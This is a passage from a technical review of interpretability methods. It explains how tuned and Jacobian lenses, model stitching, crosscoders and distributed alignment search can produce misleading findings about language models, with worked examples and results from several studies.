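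Belrose and colleagues' causal tests would not detect the problem. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. They also replaced the components along the ten most influential directions with those from another input, one token at a time. The resulting changes in the tuned lens's prediction resembled the changes in the model's output somewhat more closely than the logit lens's did. These results are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. But removing "Japan" would change both the model's answer and the lens's premature "yen", so a lens that skips ahead can pass both tests.

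The choice of lens can determine whether an effect is visible. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models prompts that called for a translation, such as from French into Chinese. With the logit lens, the English word was more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. They decided against the tuned lens because its training would teach it to map the middle-layer state to the final Chinese word, hiding the effect they were looking for. The logit lens result doesn't show that the model translates into English first. The lens only compares an activation with the output vectors of tokens, and a concept that belongs to no language may lie closest to the English ones. Wendler and colleagues favour an interpretation of this kind.

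### Replacing the fit with average slopes

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to the activation at position $t$ changes the final-layer activation at the same position and every later one, $t'$. Then they average these slopes over positions and 1,000 prompts:

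$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

With $J_\ell = I$ this is the logit lens.

To see how slopes can differ from a fit, let $u$ be 1 when the middle layer holds "Japan" and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the later layers add "yen" in an amount $v(u)$ that is flat near $u=0$ and $u=1$ and climbs from 0 to 1 in between. If only $u=0$ and $u=1$ are observed, the straight line through those points is $v=u$, so a fitted lens decodes "Japan" partly as "yen". The slope of $v$ is zero at both points, so the Jacobian lens leaves "yen" out. It can still show "Japan", which the residual stream carries directly to the last layer. "Japan" influences "yen" despite the zero slope, because deleting "Japan" altogether would delete "yen" as well.

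This advantage depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the best least-squares map from a layer's activations $h$ to $y$, the average of the final-layer activations at the current and later positions. They prove that if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution,

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

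where the right-hand side is the matrix of that least-squares map. If $u$ in the example were Gaussian, some of its values would fall on the steep part of the curve, and the average slope would equal the slope of the fitted line. The Jacobian lens would then skip ahead just as a least-squares lens does. Yan and colleagues treat the gap between the two maps as an error of the Jacobian lens. For an analyst who wants to know what a layer holds, and not what the model will say, part of that gap is an advantage.

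Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error from treating the rest of the network as linear were larger in early layers. This fits the Anthropic researchers' observation that readings from roughly the first third of a model are noisy. Barez and colleagues put the most informative range at about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. After that, the decoded tokens mostly match what the model is about to output. A variant called the R-Lens limits the build-up of error when computing the slopes, but it did not improve results in early layers in *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models.

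Sometimes the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses and got similar results, though with a single random seed. An analyst can easily compare lenses in the same way. If "Japan" appears under the logit and Jacobian lenses but not under the tuned lens, the tuned lens is probably skipping ahead. To test whether the model uses the decoded concept, the analyst can swap the activation's components along the lens vectors for "Japan" and "Mexico" and check whether the output changes from "yen" to "peso".

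### One sparse autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues used tuned lenses for a different purpose, to realign the layers for their multi-layer SAE. They wanted to know whether a feature stays active in later layers once it has appeared. This is hard to tell with a separate SAE for each layer, because the features aren't matched across layers. The multi-layer SAE treats each layer's activation as a separate training example, so every feature has one direction for the whole model. They trained Top-K SAEs with 32 active features on a billion tokens, mostly using small Pythia models.

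If the coordinates change from layer to layer, a persistent feature would need a different direction in each, and a single dictionary could miss it. Lawson and colleagues therefore expected that realigning the layers would make features persist across more of them. Their transform for layer $\ell$ and its inverse are

$$x' = x + W_\ell x + b_\ell, \qquad \hat x = (I + W_\ell)^{-1}(\hat x' - b_\ell).$$

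The SAE receives $x'$ and returns the reconstruction $\hat x'$. The inverse includes the identity matrix because the tuned-lens software stores $W_\ell$ as the difference from the identity. Inverting $W_\ell$ alone would be wrong because a lens that changes nothing has $W_\ell = 0$, which has no inverse.

They measured persistence by treating the layer $L$ as a random variable. For feature $j$ on token $t$, the probability of each layer is proportional to the feature's value there. A feature that is active in only one layer has a variance of zero. They then compared variances at three levels:

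$$R_{\text{all tokens}} = \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{one token}} = \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J)]} .$$

Here $J$ and $T$ are the feature and the token. The first ratio is high if a typical feature is active in many layers over the whole dataset. The second is high if it is also active in many layers on the same token. Suppose a feature is active only in layer 2 on one token and, equally strongly, only in layer 5 on another. The variance of its layer index is 2.25 over both tokens but zero on each token, so the feature does not persist across layers on either one.

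| Measure | Without the lens | With the lens |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{all tokens}}$ | 54–88% | 37–41% |
| $R_{\text{one token}}$ | roughly 1–10% | higher |

So even without the lens, most features behaved like the one in the example. Lawson and colleagues considered whether the SAE had learned separate copies of each feature for different layers. Such copies should have similar directions, but few pairs of features did.

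The lens reduced the first ratio, contrary to expectation, and raised the second. The ranges in the table aren't directly comparable, because 54–88% covers different models and 37–41% covers different dictionary sizes. But the first ratio also fell when Lawson and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model.

The rise in the second ratio is harder to interpret because its denominator is the numerator of the first. Suppose the total variance is 10, the average feature's variance is 7 and its variance on a single token is 0.35, so the ratios are 70% and 5%. If the lens reduces the feature's variance to 4 and leaves the other two variances unchanged, the ratios become 40% and 8.75%. The second ratio has risen although the feature is no more persistent on any token. Some of the change may still be real, since plots for a single prompt also showed features spread over slightly more layers.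 But tuned lenses could also cause that spread. They map every layer toward the same final prediction, so activations from different layers could come to share features that the model computes only at the end.

Another result casts doubt on the realignment itself. Lawson and colleagues also trained ordinary single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70M and tested each on the other layers. These SAEs transferred worse with the lens than without it, though they should have transferred better if the lens had given the layers a common basis.

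### Better reconstruction, worse behaviour

Lawson and colleagues measured both the unexplained variance and the loss added by splicing in the reconstruction.

| Model | Unexplained variance | With the lens | Added loss | With the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

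For Pythia-410M, the lens reduced the unexplained variance by a tenth but doubled the added loss. The two columns of unexplained variance aren't directly comparable, because Lawson and colleagues compute the lens values before applying the inverse. An error $e$ in the transformed space becomes $(I+W_\ell)^{-1}e$ in the original space. If the lens shrinks a direction to a tenth of its length, the inverse turns an error of 0.1 along that direction into an error of 1. This could account for the Pythia-410M result, but Lawson and colleagues don't test it. Measuring the error again after mapping back to the original space would test this explanation.

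Pythia-70M improved on both measures, but the lens didn't reduce the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the spliced model. The added loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so a reconstruction can lower it without bringing the model closer to its normal behaviour.

The same distinction matters for the negative value in the table. With the reconstruction in place, Pythia-160M predicted the text slightly better than the unmodified model did. Pythia-70M showed the same effect with the lens when the dictionary was large or many features were active. Lawson and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The improvement doesn't show that the reconstruction is unusually faithful, since a perfect reconstruction would add exactly zero loss. An analyst who sees a negative added loss should also report the KL divergence, which is zero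 only when the predictions are identical.

### Stitching two networks together

Belrose and colleagues point out that a tuned lens is a special case of model stitching, in which a map connects the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. Let $A_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ layers of the sender and $B_{>j}$ the layers after layer $j$ of the receiver. The stitched network is

$$B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big),$$

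where $T$ is usually an affine map. The researcher freezes both networks and fits only $T$. If the stitched network performs about as well as the receiver, many researchers have concluded that the two layers represent similar information.

There are two common ways to fit the stitch. Task-loss matching trains $T$ so that the stitched network gives the correct labels. Direct matching ignores the labels and minimises the distance between $T(A_{\le i}(x))$ and $B_{\le j}(x)$, the receiver's own activation for that input.

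Task-loss matching requires only that the receiver classify the stitched activations correctly, so they needn't resemble its usual ones. For example, a receiver might choose between two classes by the sign of its first coordinate, and its activations might normally lie near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A stitch that outputs $(50,0)$ and $(-50,0)$ for these classes achieves perfect accuracy with activations that the receiver never produces itself.

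Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, first suspected that a stitch might "hack" the receiver with unusual activations when they stitched together small image classifiers in all 256 ordered pairs of 16 architectures. They expected each layer to be compatible with one or two nearby layers in the other network, but late layers of the sender worked well with almost any earlier layer of the receiver. Stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed, so the map itself wasn't powerful enough to solve the task. The late layers may also have worked for an innocent reason, since they still contain the class of the image, which may be all the receiver needs. The researchers measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's usual ones, but the distances were too small to settle the question.

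Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provide much stronger evidence. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on the same images, and tested whether stitching accuracy could identify matching layers. A layer's best match should be itself within the same network, and the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design.

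| Layers compared | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, same network | 64% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Vision transformer, same network | 24% | 100% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-18, different networks | 35% | 66% | 12.5% |
| Vision transformer, different networks | 10% | 12% | 8.3% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against task-loss matching. Balogh and Jelasity started task-loss training from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is paired with itself. Training then moved away from a perfect match. They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors could almost completely separate the task-loss stitches' outputs from the receiver's normal activations, even though the stitched networks classified images well. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its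 outputs looked normal.

Direct matching doesn't reliably identify corresponding layers in transformers, where it did little better than chance between different networks. Using the remaining distance between activations instead of accuracy raised its score to 93% for ResNet-18 but only to 25% for the transformers. Minimising distance also treats all directions alike, whether or not later layers depend on them, so a poor direct match doesn't prove that two layers are incompatible. Task-loss matching is a more useful test of incompatibility because its stitch is free to use unusual activations. If the receiver still doesn't work, that is evidence that the layers are incompatible.

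### Stitching colours into a digit classifier

The late layers in those experiments did at least contain the right kind of information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used a sender without it. Their receiver recognised greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy, while the sender had learned to classify plain patches of colour without digits. They trained and tested the stitch on these patches, assigning one colour to each of the ten classes. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

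The stitch had learned to turn each colour into activations that the receiver classifies as a particular digit. This requires only ten groups of activations that an affine map can send to ten suitable places, not shared knowledge of shape. To confirm this, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender with ten random vectors, each surrounded by noisy copies. They stitched these clusters into a digit classifier, again with full success. They also stitched together a model trained on photographs and one trained on birdsong.

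Fitting the map without task loss doesn't solve this problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender on images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. It did barely better than chance on ordinary images, so it relied on the pixel. They then stitched it into a normal image classifier using images with both the object and the pixel. In the deeper layers, every way of fitting the stitch made the two models look similar, including direct matching. The pixel and the object always indicate the same class in these images, so a map can connect one model's "cat pixel" to the other's "cat".

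They break that agreement by starting from random noise for each training image and adjusting it until the sender's activation is almost the same as for the original. If the sender uses only the pixel, the new image needs the right pixel but not a recognisable cat. They then fit the stitch to the receiver's response to the new images and test it on the ordinary ones. A receiver that relies on the cat's appearance responds differently to the two versions, although the sender's activations are almost the same. Measured this way, the similarity between the pixel model and the normal classifier fell to chance in the deeper layers, while the similarity between two normal classifiers remained fairly high.

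Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed true similarity to check their measure against, and all of their experiments use image classifiers. Their result still applies to anyone who uses a fitted map to carry features from one language model to another. Matching activations on held-out text is a sensible start, but two features that always occur together in that text will look the same. To claim that both models have a court-case feature, and not just one for formal writing, the analyst also needs texts where one occurs without the other, such as court cases written in informal language.

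### Crosscoders and features that seem unique to one model

A researcher can learn a single set of features for two sets of activations instead of mapping one set onto the other. Lawson and colleagues considered doing this for layers by joining a token's activations from all layers into one long vector and training an SAE on it. They abandoned the idea because each feature would then have one value for the whole model, so they couldn't follow it from layer to layer. A shared value is an advantage, however, when the aim is to compare two models.

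A crosscoder works this way. Its encoder reads the activations of both models, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and produces one list of feature values $f$. Each model has its own decoder, so feature $i$ has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x^A - \hat x^A\rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat x^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big).$$

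The two models needn't share coordinates. Researchers find what fine-tuning changed by comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions, $d_i^A$ in the base model and $d_i^B$ in the chat model. If the length of $d_i^A$ is near zero and the length of $d_i^B$ isn't, the feature appears to be new.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can create this appearance. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $s$ to one model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $t$ of it. The relevant part of the objective is $(s-t)^2 + \lambda t$, which is smallest at

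$$t = \max\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the crosscoder reconstructs a concept's contributions of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model as 2.5 and 0. The concept then appears unique to the chat model, although it is also present, more weakly, in the base model.

A shared concept can also split into two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept's value is 2 and its direction has length 1 in each model. A single shared feature then incurs a penalty of $2(1+1) = 4$, before multiplying by $\lambda$, and two separate features incur $2 + 2 = 4$. Because these are equal, the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, and the analyst may mistake the chat model's feature for something that fine-tuning introduced.

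To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks unique to the chat model and fit the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations. In its simplest form, the multiple is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\; d_i^B\cdot x^A}{\lVert d_i^B\rVert^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2} .$$

They calculate the same number for the chat model and compare the two numbers. If they are similar, the feature isn't new. This comparison makes sense only because fine-tuning leaves the coordinates mostly unchanged. Between independently trained models, the direction $d_i^B$ would have no particular meaning in model A.

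In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, many of the supposedly new features in the standard crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty on length with a BatchTopK rule, which fixes the average number of active features per token. Without the penalty, weak contributions no longer shrink to zero. The rule also discourages splitting a concept, because two separate features take up two of the available places, while a shared feature takes up only one. The new crosscoder made far fewer of these errors, and more of the features it assigned only to the chat model were actually specific to that model.

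## Fitting a rotation to a hypothesis

A crosscoder learns its features from activations alone, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about how the model computes. DAS looks for a rotation of the activation under which interventions have the effects that the hypothesis predicts. Finding one suggests that the model uses the information as described, but the search can also succeed for other reasons because it optimises for this result.

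### How the search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain DAS with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ ,$$

and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores each input separately and then combines them. To test this, take a base input $(0,1)$ and a source input $(1,1)$, and give the base the source's value for the first input. The hypothesised algorithm now computes 1 AND 1, which is true.

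The network's activations are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ for the base and $(0.60, 1.28)$ for the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which sums to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail. But rotating both activations by $-20^\circ$ turns them into $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Copying the first coordinate there gives $(1,1)$, and rotating back gives $(0.60, 1.28)$, which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted.

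In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its inner variables.
2. Pick a base and a source input. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the model on both inputs up to a chosen layer and rotate both activations with a matrix $R$.
4. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
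5. Rotate back and run the remaining layers.
6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the model's output closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If $k=1$ and $v$ is the first row of $R$, steps 3 to 5 replace the base activation $h_b$ with

$$h_b + \big(v^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v ,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. The researcher chooses the layer and $k$. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

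The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Over $N$ pairs of inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf 1\big[\text{model's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\big].$$

An IIA of 100% means the model and the algorithm gave the same output on every swap tested. With two possible outputs, guessing scores about 50%.

### What perfect agreement leaves open

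Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results. DAS found both intermediate results in the first layer with an IIA of up to 100%. The best search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the closest neuron-aligned version of the learned rotation reached 73%. These scores are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they don't measure how well the rotation works on new ones.

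A second experiment shows that a wrong description can get a perfect score. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". They hypothesised that the model computes whether the first of the two differing words implies the second and, separately, whether the sentence contains a negation. At layer 9, DAS aligned 256 dimensions with each of these two variables and reached an IIA of 100%.

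They then held this rotation fixed and fitted a second one inside the 256 dimensions for word implication, to see whether part of that space stored one of the words. It did, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the space apparently held the identities of both words. Swapping two words also swaps the relation between them, so the interventions would have worked even if the model had not yet computed the relation. In the equality networks, the same test gave an IIA of about 50%, so those networks seemed to represent the relation itself. An analyst can run this test whenever the hypothesised variable is a function of simpler ones.

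Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. The search couldn't raise the IIA when the networks were small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The result for wide networks is a reason for caution, though, because a large enough space contains accidental directions that the search can exploit, and current language models have thousands of dimensions per layer.

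Swapping even a large subspace can fail to produce the predicted answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up more than half of all dimensions, yet swapping them produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems.

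### A direction made from two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can change the output through a direction that the model doesn't use. This direction combines two perpendicular ones. Activations along the "disconnected" direction vary with the feature, but nothing later in the model responds to them. The "dormant" direction can change the output, but its value is normally the same for both inputs. Swapping along either one alone therefore doesn't change the output.

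Now swap along the diagonal between them, $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt2$. Only the disconnected part differs between the inputs, so the swap adds

$$\tfrac12\,\big(v_{\text{disc}}^\top(h_s-h_b)\big)\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}).$$

The first half of this sum has no effect, but the second moves the activation along the dormant direction and changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It stores $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the number. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the activation's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with the component from an input of 5. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $4+1=5$, the same output that swapping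 the third coordinate would give.

MLP layers have many dimensions in which this effect can occur. In GPT-2 Small, the activation inside an MLP has 3,072 dimensions, but the matrix that maps it back to the residual stream has only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters, are therefore disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, repeat one name and stop where the other name should come next. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store ..." should be completed with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the position signal inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after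 it. They then tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a share of the original difference between the two names' scores (logits). At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They also removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the residual stream, where no direction is disconnected from everything, they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads do not use.

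| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

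The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads' attention was most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, that the MLP holds two position signals that normally cancel out. They find this unlikely, partly because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two parts of the model that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking the result by other means.

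The same pattern appeared with edits to facts in the larger GPT2-XL, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Similar directions also closely approximated the weight changes made by ROME, a method for editing facts. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Its main objection is that the test for an illusion, removing the disconnected part and seeing whether the effect shrinks, also classifies good explanations as illusions.

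They show this with the copying network. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate, $(0,0,1)$, as the faithful direction. But the output $2h_2+h_3$ doesn't change if the activation moves along $(0,-1,2)$, so the faithful direction has a disconnected part as well:

$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0,-0.4,0.8)}_{\text{disconnected}} + \underbrace{(0,0.4,0.2)}_{\text{remaining}} .$$

Swapping along the remaining part from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the faithful direction counts as an illusion by this test.

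The 20% depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length of 0.45. If that part is rescaled to length 1, the output returns to 5 and nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues expect a larger loss. The same is true of the diagonal $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because this network's output depends only on the direction $(0,2,1)$, and only the part along that direction remains of either vector. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful direction. Their conclusion that the test can't distinguish the two directions therefore holds for this network with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions and the remaining part can be dormant.

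Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no reason to expect a faithful direction to avoid disconnected dimensions. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and later layers respond to only some of them. This matches the difference between feature directions and readouts, since a feature can add something to the activation that no readout picks up. They therefore agree that the MLP directions will be common, but regard them as facts about the model's geometry. They also point out that the copying network can be seen as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways, so there may be no single correct account of it.

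In the rest of the reply, they argue that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find anything, since their own work on the Alpaca model reached about 85%. They also object to measuring the lost preference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the measured loss is about 50% although the answer is the same. In GPT-2, however, the correct name was about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and removing 47% of that preference lowers the ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because three such components together would flip the answer.

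The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues add that plots of how well each direction separates the inputs can't show which one causes the effect.

They repeated the experiment on names and scored it by IIA. The score was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% at the output of the layer's attention, 4% inside its MLP, and 70% in the residual stream after the layer. These results suggest that the position signal comes from attention, as the earlier work had found. DAS therefore gave the right answer here to an analyst who compared IIA across locations. An analyst could go wrong by fitting a direction at one location and taking any sizeable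 effect as proof that the model uses it.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' table, the residual stream direction removed more of the preference (140.7%) than swapping the entire activation did (123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such an excess comes largely from the training objective, rather than from DAS isolating the signal and leaving out interference.

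For a small change, the output moves by approximately $q^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ and $q$ is the slope of the output with respect to the activation. If we split $\Delta$ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to this total, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP, changing the whole activation removed −8% of the preference, while changing it only along the DAS direction removed 46.7%, so everything else in the MLP must account for roughly −55%.

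A swap along a direction $v$ of length 1 has the effect $(q^\top v)(v^\top\Delta)$. For a single pair of inputs, the largest value this can take is

$$\tfrac12\big(q^\top\Delta + \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big).$$

In the copying network, swapping the whole activation from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4, but swapping only along the single direction with the largest effect raises it by 8.3. Even if swapping the whole activation has no effect, so that $q^\top\Delta=0$, the best direction can still have an effect of $\tfrac12\lVert q\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert$. This direction is halfway between $\Delta$, the direction along which the inputs differ, and $q$, the direction the output responds to. Makelov and colleagues describe the same diagonal. An objective that rewards larger effects will lead the search to it.

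The usual cross-entropy objective rewards larger effects because it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the intended answer. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input. In the last activation before the output, this reduced the effect from far above that target to close to it in fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. IIA can hide an effect that is too large because it measures only which answer the model finds most likely.

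### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that a false hypothesis can meet the reasonable standard that follows from the reply to Makelov and colleagues: a high IIA on held-out inputs, preferably in the residual stream.

Sutter and colleagues begin with an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). A competent model doesn't follow this rule, but its activations probably contain a discriminating direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and a steering direction that makes plural verbs more likely. A fitted map can connect the two, so that swapping the subject's gender appears to control the verb. They call the result a parasite feature.

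This is more general than Makelov and colleagues' construction. The feature is spurious because the model doesn't connect the discriminating direction to the steering direction in its own computation. The discriminating direction doesn't have to be disconnected from the output, since the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the steering direction doesn't have to be dormant.

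The type of map matters because it determines how freely a swap can connect them. With any invertible matrix $\Phi$, swapping the first coordinate gives

$$h_b + \big(r^\top(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w ,$$

where $r$ is the first row of $\Phi$ and $w$ is the first column of $\Phi^{-1}$. The row $r$ measures how the inputs differ, and $w$ is the direction in which the activation moves. A rotation forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same vector. A general linear map only requires that $r^\top w = 1$. If the discriminating direction $D$ and the steering direction $S$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the choice

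$$r = D, \qquad w = D + \lambda S$$

is allowed for any $\lambda$. The map can then detect gender and push the verb as hard as it likes.

Sutter and colleagues prove when this works. Suppose every activation's value along $D$ is above $\delta_D$ if the feature is present and below $-\delta_D$ if it is absent. Suppose too that the output switches once the value along $S$ passes $\delta_S$ or $-\delta_S$. Let $m$ be the largest size of any activation's value along $S$, $g$ the smallest distance between such a size and $\delta_S$, and $s$ the largest difference along $D$ between two inputs of the same class. A suitable linear map exists if

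$$\frac{g}{s} > \frac{m+\delta_S}{2\,\delta_D} .$$

The push must be strong enough to switch the output when the classes differ, but weak enough to leave it unchanged when they match. For example, let $\delta_D = 2$, $s = 0.2$, $m = 1$, $\delta_S = 3$ and $g = 2$. The left side is 10 and the right side is 1, so any $\lambda$ between 1 and 10 works. With $\lambda=2$, a swap between classes moves the activation by at least 8 along $S$, and a swap within a class moves it by at most 0.4.

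For rotations, the corresponding theorem requires $\delta_D > m + \delta_S$ and a limit on how much each class varies. The example fails the inequality because 2 is less than 4. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the inputs and passes on at most half of it. The classes would have to be much further apart for a rotation to produce a perfect parasite.

In the proof, an unchanged output counts as agreement when both inputs belong to the same class. So full agreement with the algorithm also requires the unmodified model to give the algorithm's answers. It does so for addition, but not for the invented grammar rule, where it would output "the woman is".

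### Two false hypotheses in real models

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, then multiplies the first two coordinates by an invertible 2×2 matrix and leaves the rest unchanged. The intervention swaps the first coordinate.

For the grammar rule, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps in Pythia-1b at the last token of the subject, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested them on 50 new pairs. The score was the change in the log-odds of the intended verb form. Plain rotations had some effect, but adding the 2×2 matrix made it much stronger, with the best result at layer 4.

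Plain rotations gave false results in some models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.0 with a rotation and 2.8 with the extra matrix. In GPT2-medium, the rotation scored slightly higher, at 2.53 against 2.46, which means it shifted the odds about 13-fold in favour of a rule that doesn't exist. Comparing the result with a swap of the whole activation should expose this error, because replacing the full activation for "man" with the one for "woman" shouldn't make "are" more likely.

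The addition task is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. A published benchmark had proposed that models add two-digit numbers with a carry variable, but researchers using plain rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B. With the 2×2 matrix, swapping the carry between problems changed the tens digit as predicted. Sutter and colleagues trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 others, so overfitting to particular problems can't explain the success.

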